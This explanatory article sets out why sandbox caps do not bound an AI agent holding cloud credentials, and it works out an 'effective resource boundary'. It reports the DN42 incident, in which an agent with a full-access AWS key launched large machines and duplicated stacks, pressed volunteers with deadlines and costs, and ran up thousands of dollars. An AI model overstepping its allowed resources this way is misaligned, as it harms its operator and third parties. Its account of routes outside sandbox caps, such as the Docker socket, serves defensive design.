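# Sandbox limits and cloud credentials: where an AI agent's resource boundary lies

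## What a container limit measures and what a cloud credential allows

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next action and ordinary software carries it out. The actions available to the model, such as running a shell command, editing a file or searching the web, are called tools. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that coding agents follow. The model emits a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. The agent framework, the software wrapped around the model, parses the request, starts a new process to run the tool and returns the output to the model for the next step.

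Operators usually run those processes in a sandbox, which is an isolated container or a small virtual machine. A container is a group of processes that have their own files and network but share the host's operating-system kernel, while a virtual machine has its own kernel. On Anthropic's hosted agent platform, each session gets a fresh Linux container, according to *Cloud environment setup*. Operators then set local limits on the sandbox's processor time, memory, disk space and running time.

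Many agents also hold cloud credentials that let them create machines, databases or jobs outside the sandbox, where the local cap does not apply. An agent's effective resource boundary is the most it can consume in the sandbox and through its credentials combined, which can be far more than the cap allows.

### How Linux caps a container

Linux limits containers with control groups, or cgroups. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's reference document for the current version, describes them as a tree in which every process belongs to exactly one group. The kernel places each new process in the same group as the process that started it. A limit on a group covers everything beneath it, and groups further down can tighten the limit but not loosen it. Heo writes that "nothing can escape the resource restrictions imposed by the parent", so an agent cannot exceed its limit by starting more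 processes, or by dividing its group into smaller ones if the operator allows that.

A file named cpu.max sets the processor limit with two numbers, an amount of processor time and a period, both in microseconds. A setting of 200,000 per 100,000 gives the group the equivalent of two full cores. Once the processes have used their share, the kernel pauses them until the next period begins, which slows the work but doesn't kill any process.

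Memory is harder to limit than processor time because a process that holds memory cannot simply wait for the next period. Heo describes two thresholds. Above memory.high, the kernel slows the group's processes and tries to reclaim memory from them, but exceeding this threshold never triggers a kill. If the group reaches memory.max and the kernel cannot free enough memory, its out-of-memory killer ends a process inside the group and leaves processes outside it alone. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, uses the same kernel mechanisms to enforce processor limits by throttling and memory limits by out-of-memory kills.

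The kernel's memory total for a control group includes the processes' own memory, cached file data, kernel data structures and the buffers of open network connections, all of which are on the host. A message to a remote server adds a few kilobytes to a network buffer, but the kernel doesn't count anything the server does in response towards any group.

### The caps that hosted sandboxes apply

Companies that host agents publish their resource limits, which are modest. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* covers AgentCore Runtime, Amazon's service for hosting agents. Customers cannot raise the hardware limit of a session there. Qoder's *Container reference* gives the default limits for a service that runs agents in the cloud. Cloudflare set its limits for the open beta of its container service. According to Cloudflare's *Limits*, its Sandbox SDK, a toolkit for running code in isolation,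 has the same limits as those containers.

| Sandbox | Processor | Memory | Disk | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, AgentCore Runtime session | 2 vCPU | 8 GB | 1 GB of session storage | 8 hours |
| Qoder, agent session | 4 vCPU | 8 GB | 25 GB, about 18 GB usable | 30 minutes per turn |
| Cloudflare, largest custom container | 4 vCPU | 12 GiB | 20 GB | no figure given |

A vCPU is a virtual processor core. Some hosts don't commit to fixed numbers. Mistral AI, for example, varies processor, memory and disk by plan, and treats long-running compute and the training of large models as out of scope. An agent that needs a week of running time or a large graphics processor has to get it outside its sandbox, which is one ordinary reason to give the agent a cloud credential.

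A cap on one container does not limit the number of containers either. Cloudflare's beta limits allowed 1,500 vCPU across all containers running at once, enough for 375 of the largest size.

### What local caps do well

Zheng and colleagues measured the computing resources that coding agents use. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on software-repair tasks from the SWE-rebench benchmark. The agent worked on 111 tasks with the model GLM-4.7-Flash on a local graphics processor, and on 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 over Anthropic's API. Each task had its own container, and the researchers sampled processor and memory use every second.

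Operating-system work took 55–60% of the total time, and the model's reasoning took the rest. Starting the container and the agent accounted for 31–48% of the total, and running tools for 13–24%. Most of the start-up delay came from the container software preparing very large images (2.9 to 17.3 GB), so a platform that keeps containers warm should spend a smaller share of its time on operating-system work.

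The memory findings are more informative about caps. The agent framework used about 185 MB throughout. Test suites and package installations pushed use up to between 500 MB and 2 GB, often for only a second or two. In the most extreme task, on a medical-imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB against an average of 264 MB, a ratio of 15.4. The paper's abstract gives that ratio without noting that it is the worst case among 144 runs. Processor use averaged 13.2% of a single core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM. Memory therefore limits how many agents fit on one machine. With peaks of 2–4 GB per agent, a machine with 128 GB holds 32 to 64 agents while most of its processor stands idle.

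With that many agents running together, a hard memory limit is worth having. The memory used by one agent's test run can grow by up to 2.9 GB within a second, and without a cap it would take that memory from the other agents. A cap confines the failure to one group. The right cap is hard to choose because one set at peak use wastes over 90% of the memory it reserves, by the paper's estimate, while one set at average use kills processes during bursts and can destroy the agent's accumulated working context.

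Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to give each tool call its own small cgroup and add a kernel controller that slows low-priority agents where the standard kernel would kill them. They tested it on three recorded runs that together needed about 1,233 MB but had only 1,100 MB to share. The standard kernel killed one run, while all three finished with the controller.

This evidence is early. The measurements cover one agent framework and one benchmark, and the controller test replayed recorded memory traces at 50 times normal speed, without a live agent. The measured containers had no resource limits, so the figures describe agents' demand for resources but don't show how agents behave when they hit a cap. In the Haiku runs, the model's computation took place on remote servers, so no cgroup on the test machine recorded it, even though the agent caused it.

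### Accounts, credentials, quotas and budgets

A cloud provider such as AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure rents out computing resources. It keeps a customer's resources in a cloud account and bills that account for them. Customers create, change and delete resources through the cloud API, a set of network requests that any program can send.

To make such a request, the sender needs a credential, which is a key, token or attached role that lets its holder make authorized calls. The provider ties each credential to a principal, the identity under which it authorizes calls. A principal may be an individual user, a role or a service account set up for a program. Its permissions list what it may do and to which resources. The principal and its permissions determine the credential scope, meaning the actions the credential allows and the resources, regions and accounts it can reach. A credential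 works for whoever holds it, and unless the account's owner has set extra conditions, the provider treats a call from an agent's container the same as one from an engineer's laptop.

Two kinds of limit apply to the account. A quota is the provider's cap on how much of a resource can exist or run at once, or on how much a customer can use in a given period. AWS allows each account 5,000 active AgentCore sessions by default in its Northern Virginia region and raises the number on request. The quota scope is the unit over which the provider counts, in this case one account in one region. A budget is a sum of money that the account's owner sets for a period. The provider compares it with billing data and sends a warning when spending nears or passes it.

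### How a credential reaches the sandbox

The simplest way to get a credential into the container is an environment variable, a named value that every program started there can read. Qoder does this when a user links its credential store, the Vault, to a session, and the agent's commands run as root, the administrator account, inside the container. Claude Code's cloud sessions copy their configured values into environment variables at start-up, and Anthropic warns users against putting API keys there because any command can read them. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about the alternative. According to the version with that warning, cloud environments have no dedicated secrets store, while another version describes network secrets that a session can use but cannot read.

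Files are the second way a credential can reach the container. An operator may mount a key file on purpose, or the key may arrive with the code. When Claude Code uploads a local repository to a cloud session from macOS or Linux, it leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest credentials, such as .env files and private keys. According to Anthropic, the session still starts with the committed version of such a file if there is one, so a key that a developer once committed is uploaded with the repository. On native Windows, Claude Code uploads the uncommitted changes to these files too.

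An operator can attach a role to a machine or container instead of copying a key into it. The cloud provider then supplies short-lived keys to any process inside that requests them. These keys expire within hours, but the process can request new ones as long as the role stays attached.

The last route is a login inherited from the developer. An agent running on a laptop can use anything the developer is signed in to, with the developer's full permissions. Hosted services offer a more controlled version. Anthropic explains that developers who already use GitHub's command-line tool can connect Claude Code's cloud sessions to GitHub from their terminal. In Anthropic's hosted environments, the GitHub credential then stays on Anthropic's servers, and a proxy adds it to each request after the request leaves the virtual machine. This protects the key from theft, but the agent can still clone and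 push with the same authority as if it held the key.

An agent can use a credential only if it has a network path to the API, and default network access varies by product. Qoder's containers can reach the whole public internet unless the user restricts them. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, internet access is on while the setup script runs and off by default once the agent starts work, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*. Users can turn it back on.

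### One call that creates a virtual machine

For example, an agent might run in a session capped at 2 vCPU and 8 GB of memory and hold a credential that permits RunInstances, the API action that starts virtual machines on AWS's EC2 service.

1. The model asks for a shell command: the AWS command-line tool, with a machine type, a disk image and the number of machines. The framework starts the tool as a new process, and the kernel places it in the container's cgroup.
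2. The tool finds the credential, signs the request with it and sends the request over an encrypted connection. The container uses perhaps a second or two of processor time, the memory of one short-lived process and a few kilobytes of network traffic.
3. The EC2 service verifies the signature, identifies the principal, checks its permissions and compares the request with the account's quota in that region. The request contains no trace of the container's cap, and none of these checks refers to it.
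4. EC2 starts the machine on a host in an AWS data centre, with its own kernel and with as much processor and memory as the chosen type provides. The service returns an identifier, the tool prints it and exits, and the container's memory use falls back to where it was.
5. AWS charges the account in which the machine runs until someone stops or terminates it.

The session itself is limited to 2 vCPU for 8 hours, or 16 vCPU-hours. A single 96-vCPU machine, a size AWS routinely offers, uses that much in ten minutes.

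AWS offers a second compute type, Instances, for customers who want more than the capped session provides. With it, AgentCore itself calls RunInstances in the customer's account and draws on that account's EC2 quotas. InfoQ (2026) reports that customers pay the standard EC2 rates plus a management fee, and AWS lets these sessions run for up to 14 days and use graphics processors. AgentCore also manages and terminates the machines it starts. When an agent calls the API directly, no service does this unless the agent's operator builds one.

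When the session ends, Qoder immediately destroys the container and its files. AWS's *Compute*, a design document for a sample coding-agent project, also prescribes tearing down the session and discarding its local state. Linux's cgroup.kill ends every process in a group and in all the groups beneath it, but the virtual machine is not among those processes. The container isolated the agent, while the agent's work was billed to the account. Operating-system researchers distinguish these two roles as protection domain and resource principal. The machine therefore keeps running, with its disk volume and network interface, and any record of its identifier that the agent kept only in the container is gone. Charges continue until the machine shuts itself down or somebody with access to the account finds it and terminates it.

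## Who is charged for work that a container starts elsewhere

A protection domain is the boundary around what a piece of code may touch, such as its own memory and files. A resource principal is the entity to which a system charges processor time, memory and other resources. Most operating systems of the 1990s gave both roles to the process, which works well for a program that does one job in one process. Banga, Druschel and Mogul showed in *Resource containers* (1999) that the process does not suit both roles in a busy web server, and proposed separating them. Their distinction, made for a single machine, also explains why a container's cap does not limit a virtual machine created with the container's credential.

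### One web server, many activities

Starting a new process for every connection is slow, so the fast web servers of the late 1990s handled hundreds or thousands of connections in a single process. The kernel treated that process as a single resource principal, so a server's owner who wanted to prioritize paying customers could not tell the kernel which work was for which customer.

Dynamic pages, which a server builds on request, had the opposite problem. A separate program usually produced them through an interface called CGI, running as its own process so that a crash would not bring down the server. One client's request then occupied two processes, which the kernel treated as unrelated. Much of the work of answering a request also went into handling network packets. Most kernels did this during interrupts and charged the time to whichever process happened to be running, or to no process.

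Banga and colleagues introduced a new kernel object, the resource container, to hold the account for one independent activity, such as serving one connection. Despite the name, it is not a container in today's sense, because it isolates nothing. It records what the activity uses and carries settings such as a priority or a limit. The charge follows an activity in these steps:

1. The server creates a resource container for a new connection and binds the connection's socket to it. From then on the kernel charges the handling of that connection's packets to the container.
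2. The thread that works on the connection binds itself to the same container, so the kernel charges its processor time there too. If the thread turns to another client, it switches to that client's container.
3. For a dynamic page, the server passes the container on to the CGI process, and the work of the second process goes on the same account.
4. The kernel destroys the container once no process refers to it and no thread is bound to it.

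Resource containers form a tree, and a parent's settings constrain its children. An administrator can therefore cap the resources used by a whole class of requests without knowing how the server divides the work.

### What the prototype showed

The researchers built the mechanism into the Digital UNIX kernel. Creating a new resource container for every request left their web server's throughput effectively unchanged.

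The dynamic-page experiment most closely resembles an agent that starts work in other processes. Some clients requested dynamic pages that each took about two seconds of processor time, while others fetched small static files. On the unmodified system, four simultaneous dynamic requests left the main server process with 40% of the processor, and static throughput fell to 44% of its maximum. The researchers then put every dynamic request's container under one parent container and capped the parent at 30% of the processor in one run and 10% in another. The kernel enforced both caps almost exactly, and static throughput stayed nearly constant as the number of dynamic requests rose from one to five.

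They also tested Lazy Receiver Processing, an earlier design that charges network handling to the process receiving the traffic but keeps the process as the resource principal. Static throughput fell even further than on the unmodified kernel, because the old kernel had undercharged the main server process for its network traffic and accurate accounting removed that advantage. More precise measurement did not help while the kernel still divided the machine among processes, which were the wrong unit.

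In another experiment, hostile clients flooded the server with bogus connection requests. At about 10,000 requests a second, the unmodified system did effectively no useful work. With their traffic in a low-priority container, the server kept about 73% of its maximum throughput at 70,000 requests a second. In an informal test, three guest web servers ran on the same machine, each with a fixed share of the processor. Each server's total processor use, including the processes it started for dynamic pages, matched its share exactly.

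These results come from one prototype on a 500 MHz workstation and mostly concern processor time. The prototype could bind sockets, but not disk files, to a resource container. All the work also ran under one kernel, which could track it and assign every charge.

### Four cases of growing distance

The 30% cap held because the container for every dynamic request was under the capped parent. A limit applies only to work charged to the account it is set on, so if the kernel had charged those requests to another account, the cap would not have covered them, no matter who caused the work.

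The table applies this principle to four kinds of work that a container can cause.

| Work the container causes | Counter that rises | Limit that applies |
|---|---|---|
| A child process in the same container | The container's | The container's |
| Kernel work not charged to the container | The host's total | None that the container carries |
| Another container or pod, which the host or cluster starts | The new container's | The new container's own, and any on its parent group or namespace |
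| A resource created through a cloud API | The cloud account's | The account's quota |

A child process shares its parent's control group and therefore that group's cap. According to Heo, memory stays charged to the group that first used it until the system releases it, even if the process later moves to another group. The kernel can also cap the number of processes in a group, and it refuses to start another once the group reaches that number. When processes from several groups share the same memory, Heo describes which group is charged as indeterminate.

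When the kernel handles one container's network traffic, it can take processor time from other containers on the host. *Iron* (Khalid, Rozner and colleagues, 2018) charges that work to the container that caused it, which reduced slowdowns of up to six times to less than 5%.

Docker is widely used software for running containers. It relies on a daemon, a background program on the host, to start them. Other programs send requests to the daemon through a socket, which appears on the host as a special file. Operators sometimes make that file available inside a container so that software there can start containers too. Testcontainers' *Patterns for running tests inside a Docker container* describes this setup for a library that launches containers for automated tests. A coding agent may need the same access to run the tests of a project that uses such a library.

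The daemon runs the new containers directly on the host, so Personal Programming Notes (2017), a developer's blog, calls them siblings rather than children of the container that requested them. According to the daemon's manual (Docker, 2015), their resource use is charged to a parent group set for all the daemon's containers. By default, this is either a group named docker or the one that holds system services, regardless of the caller's own group. Whoever sends the request also chooses the new container's limits, if it has any. An operator can cap the parent group, but the cap applies to all the daemon's containers together, not separately to those the agent requested.

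Access to the Docker socket also undermines the protection domain. Datadog's container security rule *Containers should not mount the Docker socket docker.sock inside them* warns that mounting the socket effectively gives processes in the container full control of the host. Docker does not give containers access to the socket by default.

When a container runs its own Docker daemon, the work that daemon starts is still charged to the container. tinyland-inc's *Docker Builds*, the documentation of a small software project, describes a build system that works this way. Its limits of 4 cores and 8 GiB cover the whole job, including the nested daemon and whatever it builds. However, this daemon needs privileged mode, which weakens the isolation between the container and its host. Cloudflare also documents a way to run a Docker daemon inside its hosted sandboxes, where nested containers share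 the sandbox's processor and memory. Personal Programming Notes advises against nesting because the two layers' security profiles can conflict and their file systems may be incompatible. It recommends using the host's socket instead, for reasons unrelated to resource limits, but doing so moves the charge out of the container.

Kubernetes extends the same pattern across many machines. It runs containers in units called pods, and a pod with the right permission can request more pods from the cluster. A contributor to the forum thread *Approach to running sibling containers on demand inside a pod* prefers this to running a Docker daemon in the pod. The new pod may run on a different machine, where the first pod's control group does not exist. The new pod has its own limits, and if the administrators have set a quota on its namespace (a named division of the cluster), it counts towards that quota.

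**A cloud API call.** In the earlier example, the 96-vCPU machine counted towards the account's quota and left the container's own counters almost unchanged. Work can also move to a cloud account without any change in the agent's task. Docker sells Testcontainers Cloud, which runs the containers that tests need in a cloud service instead of on the local machine. If a test suite starts a large database through a nested daemon, the sandbox's cap covers the database. With the host's socket, the database uses the host's resources outside that cap. With the cloud service, it doesn't appear in any counter on the local machine.

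### Systems in which the charge follows the request

Banga and colleagues compare their design with several older systems that carried a charge across the boundary between programs. Real-Time Mach let one program pass its processor reservation to another, so that one account was charged for the work of both. In Mach and Spring, a thread could cross into another protection domain while the system kept charging the same principal. Some mainframe systems treated all of a user's processes as a single principal, but applied their limits over periods on the order of hundreds of minutes or more. In each case, the operating system controlled both sides of the boundary.

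Linux machines with many users can do something similar. systemd starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, and its *CGROUP DELEGATION* document describes a default arrangement in which each user has a separate control group. An administrator can therefore set one limit for everything in a user's sessions. System services and containers belong in other branches of the control group tree, so if a user asks a Docker daemon with default settings for a container, the container's resource use is charged outside the user's own group.

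Research clusters have had to charge a job for work that its user starts on another machine. Many clusters use Slurm, a scheduler that gives each user's job a share of the cluster's machines, called nodes. Users may also log in to a node directly over SSH, a remote login protocol, and without further measures the programs they start there run outside the job's allotment. SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt*, documentation from Slurm's developer, describes a module that works out which job an SSH connection came from and "adopts" the connection into that job. By default it refuses users who have no job on the node. CoreWeave's *pam_slurm_adopt*, from a cloud company that offers Slurm clusters, adds that the module puts the new processes under the job's control group, so the job's limits apply to them and they end with the job. CoreWeave leaves customers to configure the module, and its nodes accept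 SSH logins by default from version 8.0 of its product.

The charge doesn't always follow the work completely. In a 2019 comment on SchedMD's support ticket *Work-around for systemd-logind memory cgroup issues*, an administrator listed the control groups of a shell opened over SSH after installing a fix. The system counted the shell's memory under the user and the job, as intended, but counted its disk traffic under the general group for user sessions. That machine used the older version of control groups, which allows a separate tree for each resource. A user may also have several jobs on the node, and the module cannot always determine which one a connection came from. On systems with the older control groups, it then picks the newest job by default, which may end before the one the user meant to check. The work is still charged to the right user, but possibly to the wrong job.

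Slurm can do this because one organisation runs both machines. The receiving node can find out which job opened the connection and place the new processes in its own control group for that job. A cloud provider can do neither, because many containers may be using the principal that a request identifies, and the agent's control group exists only on the agent's host. Charging the account is correct from the provider's point of view, because the customer has agreed to pay for whatever the account's credentials create.

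Naming the container in every cloud request would not by itself extend the container's cap to cloud resources, because the two are measured in different units. A control group limits processor time per period and bytes of memory on one host, while a cloud provider counts virtual machines, databases and requests and converts their use into money. Most operators would not want the sandbox's cap to apply to cloud resources anyway, since agents often hold a credential for work that is too large for the sandbox. For such an agent, the operator needs a second limit on the cloud resources it creates and a counter that rises only when that agent creates them.

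## The effective resource boundary, defined and calculated

The effective resource boundary is how much an agent could create in the cloud without a limit. An operator who wants to set a limit needs to know this first. Calculating it requires the sandbox's cap, the permissions behind each of the agent's credentials, and the quotas of the accounts those permissions cover.

### The formula

For one kind of resource, such as vCPUs, the boundary is:

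B = L + c₁(Q₁ − U₁) + c₂(Q₂ − U₂) + …

L is the local cap. Each later term covers one quota scope in which the agent's credentials let it create something, such as one service in one account and region. Q is the quota for that scope and U is what the account already uses, so Q − U remains for the agent. c converts the provider's unit into the unit of B. If a provider counts database servers and the largest has 64 vCPUs, c is 64.

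The sum counts each quota scope once, however many credentials reach it. Two keys to the same account and region share one remainder, while a single key that works in ten regions adds ten terms for every service with a regional quota. The sum includes only quotas for actions the credentials permit. A credential that can only read data adds nothing, and one that can start functions but not virtual machines adds only the quota for functions. Where one action counts towards two quotas, the operator uses only the smaller remainder, because the agent has to stop when the first quota runs out. A permitted action with no quota makes B unlimited for that resource, and the operator then has to look for some other limit.

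Because an account's use rises and falls, the lowest recent value of U gives the safer estimate. An agent that runs at night may find much more unused quota than is available during the day. If the credential also lets the agent delete other people's machines, U should be set to zero, because the agent can free their share of the quota and take it.

Memory, disk space and network traffic each need a separate calculation, as does each agent with its own credentials. Agents that share an account also share its unused quota, so adding their boundaries together would count that quota more than once.

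B is a worst case. An agent that corrects spelling mistakes has the same B as one that runs load tests if both hold the same key in sandboxes of the same size. B is meant for estimating how much a bug, a misread instruction or a stolen key could cost, and the agent's normal behaviour doesn't help with that estimate. B may be a poor guide to next month's bill because it is so far above normal use.

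### Amount, rate and total

B is an amount at one time, such as the number of vCPUs running. An operator also needs to know how fast the agent can create resources and how much it can use in total over a period, in units such as vCPU-hours. Providers bill mostly for the total, but many of their quotas limit only the amount in use at one time.

According to AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, a quota limits how many vCPUs an account's running EC2 virtual machines may have in total in one region, whatever their type. With a quota of 256 vCPUs, a customer could run 32 machines of 8 vCPUs or 16 machines of 16 vCPUs. A launch request that would exceed the quota fails, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*.

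An agent that starts 256 vCPUs and leaves them running stays within that quota indefinitely, because the number of running vCPUs never rises. It uses 6,144 vCPU-hours in the first day and 43,008 in the first week. If R is the remote part of B, total use after T hours can reach R × T, and the quota doesn't limit T.

The vCPU count also leaves out some costs. AWS does not count stopped machines towards the quota or charge for their processors, but it still charges for their disks. An agent could start a group of machines, stop them and start another group, and the disks would accumulate while the vCPU count kept returning to zero. AWS has a separate quota for disk storage, which needs its own calculation. Capacity reservations, which hold machines ready for a customer, count towards the vCPU quota even when unused.

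The rate at which an agent can start vCPUs determines how much time an operator has to react. An agent that can start 64 vCPUs a minute fills a quota of 256 in four minutes. At 4 vCPUs a minute, filling it takes about an hour, which is valuable if somebody is watching. If nobody is, the slower start saves only about half an hour of usage at the full quota, which makes almost no difference to the monthly bill.

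The total is limited if both the credential and the resources expire. Suppose the credential works for T hours, no resource can run for longer than D hours, and nothing the agent leaves behind can create more resources. The last resource then ends no later than T + D hours after the start, so the total cannot exceed R × (T + D). EC2 does not limit how long an ordinary machine runs, so unless the operator sets a limit, D is infinite and a one-hour key can start a machine that runs for a year.

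Daily or monthly quotas limit total use within each period, but the allowance renews when the next period begins.

### A 2-vCPU container that can create functions

AWS Lambda runs functions, which are short programs that a customer uploads and AWS executes on request on machines it manages. Suppose that an agent works in a container with 2 vCPUs and 8 GB of memory, and that its credential lets it create and invoke functions in one region. AWS's *Lambda quotas* gives the numbers needed for the calculation:

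- An account can have 1,000 function executions running at once in a region by default.
- Each execution can have up to 10,240 MB of memory.
- AWS allocates processor power in proportion to memory, and 1,769 MB corresponds to one vCPU.
- Each function can add 1,000 execution environments, the isolated copies in which it runs, every 10 seconds.
- An ordinary function can run for up to 15 minutes.

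An execution with the maximum memory has 10,240 ÷ 1,769, or about 5.79 vCPUs, so a thousand of them have about 5,790 vCPUs and 10,000 GB of memory. The agent can reach that in about ten seconds with a single function. B is therefore 2 + 5,790 vCPUs, almost 2,900 times the local cap, and 8 + 10,000 GB of memory.

At that size, the functions use 16 vCPU-hours in about ten seconds, while the 2-vCPU session in the first section took its full eight hours to use the same amount.

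Maintaining the load takes very little work in the container. Each execution ends after 15 minutes at most, so the agent has to request 4,000 new ones an hour, or slightly more than one a second. If it sends the requests asynchronously, it doesn't have to wait for a function to finish, and AWS limits the request rate only through the number of concurrent executions. Over a day the functions would use about 139,000 vCPU-hours, while the container could use at most 48.

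The 15-minute limit gives this agent a finite D. If its key expired after an hour and the functions could not start others, the total would be at most 5,790 × 1.25, or about 7,240 vCPU-hours.

These figures depend on several assumptions. New AWS accounts start with lower Lambda quotas for concurrency and memory, which AWS raises automatically as the account's usage grows. AWS doesn't list the reduced values, so an operator has to look up the account's quotas in the Service Quotas console, which also shows current use.

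The calculation also assumes U is zero. All the functions in the region share the 1,000 executions, so if the company's own software is using 400, the agent can use 600, or about 3,470 vCPUs. If it uses all 600, the company's software has no spare capacity for a busy hour, so reaching the boundary can cause an outage as well as a large bill.

The work must also suit Lambda. An agent can split jobs such as converting images, testing many configurations or sending web requests into parts that run separately, but it could not run one large database this way. Lastly, the credential must allow the agent to give each function a role to run under, and that role's permissions can widen the boundary further.

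Other accounts can have a higher boundary than this example, because AWS can raise the concurrency quota to tens of thousands on request. With a quota of 10,000, one function would need 100 seconds to reach it. An agent with permission to create functions could avoid most of that delay, because the scaling limit applies to each function separately. Ten functions could reach the quota in ten seconds, and AWS accepts 15 management requests a second, enough to create them in under a second.

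Network traffic needs a separate line in the estimate. AWS allows each execution environment 625 megabits per second by default, so a thousand of them could together send 625 gigabits, or about 78 GB, every second.

### Separate quotas within one provider

Lambda's two newer forms, MicroVMs (small virtual machines) and Web Functions (which run web servers), have their own quotas. A credential that allows both of these and ordinary Lambda functions can use three remainders in each region. The table shows the defaults for AWS's Northern Virginia region and the default for EC2's standard machine families, which exclude graphics processors and other special hardware.

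| Service | Most at one time | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda functions | 1,000 executions, about 5,790 vCPUs | 15 minutes |
| Lambda MicroVMs | 1,024 GB, about 512 vCPUs | 8 hours |
| Lambda Web Functions | 2,000 vCPUs | 15 minutes per request |
| EC2 standard machines | 5 vCPUs | No limit |

The MicroVM figure for vCPUs assumes 2 GB of memory per vCPU, the ratio in the sizes that AWS lists. AWS lets MicroVMs temporarily burst to four times their memory quota. An account can start five MicroVMs a second, so an agent would need about 100 seconds to fill the quota with 2 GB machines. The three forms of Lambda total roughly 8,300 vCPUs in one region before any bursting.

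EC2's default is much smaller, and the default for graphics processors and most other special hardware is zero. These EC2 defaults come from the European Sovereign Cloud version of AWS's guide, and accounts elsewhere may have different values. An operator who counted only virtual machines would estimate the boundary of the 2-vCPU container at 7 vCPUs. Including ordinary Lambda functions raises the estimate to about 5,800.

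The gap partly reflects differences in billing and duration. A Lambda execution ends by itself, while a virtual machine can run for months. Five EC2 vCPUs left running unnoticed for a year use about 43,800 vCPU-hours, which a full Lambda allocation uses in less than eight hours. The operator of an unattended account has reason to worry about both long-running virtual machines and short bursts of Lambda use.

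### The DN42 agent

In May 2026, an agent with an AWS key ran up a bill of $6,531.30 for its operator in about a day. The main account is Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). DN42 is a private network whose members, mostly hobbyists, practise with the routing technology that runs the Internet's backbone, and many of them connect small rented servers. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* and *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post written with AI assistance, retell the story from Lan Tian's post and the discussion around it.

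1. The operator asked the agent to join DN42 and make an index of the network, and gave it an AWS key with full access to the account.
2. On 9 May the agent opened an issue, a public request, in DN42's registry. It asked an administrator to register it because its instructions did not let it write code in repositories. It gave a deadline of the following week, when the AWS key would expire. The volunteers told it to read the registration guide and to ask its owner for permission, which the owner gave.
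3. Later that day it submitted a registration request that included its plan to scan the address block fd00::/8 every hour at a combined 100 gigabits per second.
4. It chose five m8g.12xlarge machines for this. Each has 48 vCPUs, making 240 in total, and a network connection of 22.5 gigabits per second. It added load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, and Lambda functions.
5. It created all of this with CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds a group of resources, called a stack, from a template. According to InfoQ, it then applied the template repeatedly and duplicated the stack.
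6. While waiting for approval, it reminded the volunteers that its machines were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour".
7. About a day after the start, the operator saw the charges on a payment card and stopped the agent. An email on 10 May, apparently from the same person, asked DN42's members to help pay the bill. AWS later reduced it to $1,894, a cut of 71%.

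The block contains 2¹²⁰ addresses, so no number of machines could have completed the scan. Even one of its smallest standard subdivisions has 2⁶⁴ addresses, and probing each once at 100 gigabits per second would take thousands of years. The scan could therefore have kept any number of machines busy until a limit or a person stopped it. InfoQ cites community estimates that a $5-a-month server could have handled the workload, presumably a scan of only the addresses that members use.

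The facts come from Lan Tian's account, which includes logs and messages from the people involved, and from the operator's reports. The operator reported both the size of the bill and the reduction, and the blog post's author did not verify the bill independently. Some doubt is reasonable because one DN42 member thought the first message did not read like an agent's and suspected a scam, and a person asking strangers for donations has a motive to exaggerate a bill. The public requests are better evidence, since the volunteers answered them as they arrived.

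### What the bill could consist of

Running five machines for a day doesn't account for $6,531.30. An m8g.12xlarge lists for a little over $2 an hour in AWS's US regions, so five of them cost about $260 for 24 hours. DN42 members guessed that the machines were in Singapore, where prices are higher, but even at prices 25% higher, the total would be only about $325.

The duplicated stacks account for more of the bill. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* quotes one member complaining of "30 aws servers", which would be six copies of the original five. If that number is right and all of them ran for a full day, they cost about $1,550 at US prices. Machines alone would account for the whole bill only if about 25 copies, or 6,000 vCPUs, ran all day, and neither retelling mentions a number close to that.

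Load balancers probably added little to the cost. AWS charges for a partial hour of an Application Load Balancer as a full hour, so creating them repeatedly costs more than their running time suggests. But the hourly price is a few cents, and a hundred of them would add less than $100 a day before traffic charges.

Outbound traffic could account for the roughly $5,000 left after thirty machines. AWS does not charge for data a machine receives from the Internet. For data it sends, CU Boulder's *AWS*, a cost guide for the University of Colorado's researchers, uses a price of $0.09 per GB after a free 100 GB each month. At that price, $5,000 would pay for about 55,000 GB, which five of the agent's machines could send in a little over an hour at full speed.

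The planned scan of DN42 cannot have produced that traffic, because the registration request was still open when the operator stopped the agent. The volunteers may have caused some of it. Lan Tian writes that the volunteers reached an unspoken agreement to waste the agent's tokens and the money spent on its AWS resources, and he titled one section of his post "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (egress is outbound traffic). Traffic is therefore a plausible explanation for most of the bill, but confirming it would require an itemised invoice.

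The uncertainty affects which limit to choose. A vCPU quota would have contained the cost if the machines caused most of it, but if traffic did, the quota would have helped only indirectly, by reducing the number of machines that could send traffic.

### Which limit would have stopped it

The sandbox's cap could not have stopped the machines, since they ran outside the sandbox. The key was not due to expire for about a week, and the operator had the bill within a day. Even a one-hour key would have lasted long enough to create the first five machines, which would have kept running after it expired. But it would have prevented later copies of the stack, which may have reduced the bill considerably.

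The operator's remedy was a new, smaller agent with a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. At that speed a machine sends at most 1,080 GB a day, which costs about $97 at $0.09 per GB. The limit would have controlled the traffic if the agent could not remove it, but an agent can easily change a setting in a scanning program it runs. A key without permission to start machines would have been more reliable, and joining DN42 does not require a machine with 48 vCPUs.

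AWS consultant Tobias Schmidt, quoted by InfoQ, recommends rules that deny expensive machine types to the accounts agents use. Such a rule would have rejected the m8g.12xlarge. Schmidt adds that limiting an agent to small machines caps the damage it can do, but that is true only if something also limits how many it can launch. Sixty 4-vCPU machines have 240 vCPUs in total, the same as the agent's five m8g.12xlarge machines, and the rule would allow all sixty.

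He also suggests alerts on the API call that starts machines. AWS records such calls within minutes, while the cost can take up to a day to appear in billing data. With such an alert, the DN42 operator could have learned of the first machines the same morning or afternoon, for about the price of a meal. Somebody would still have to read the alert and shut the machines down.

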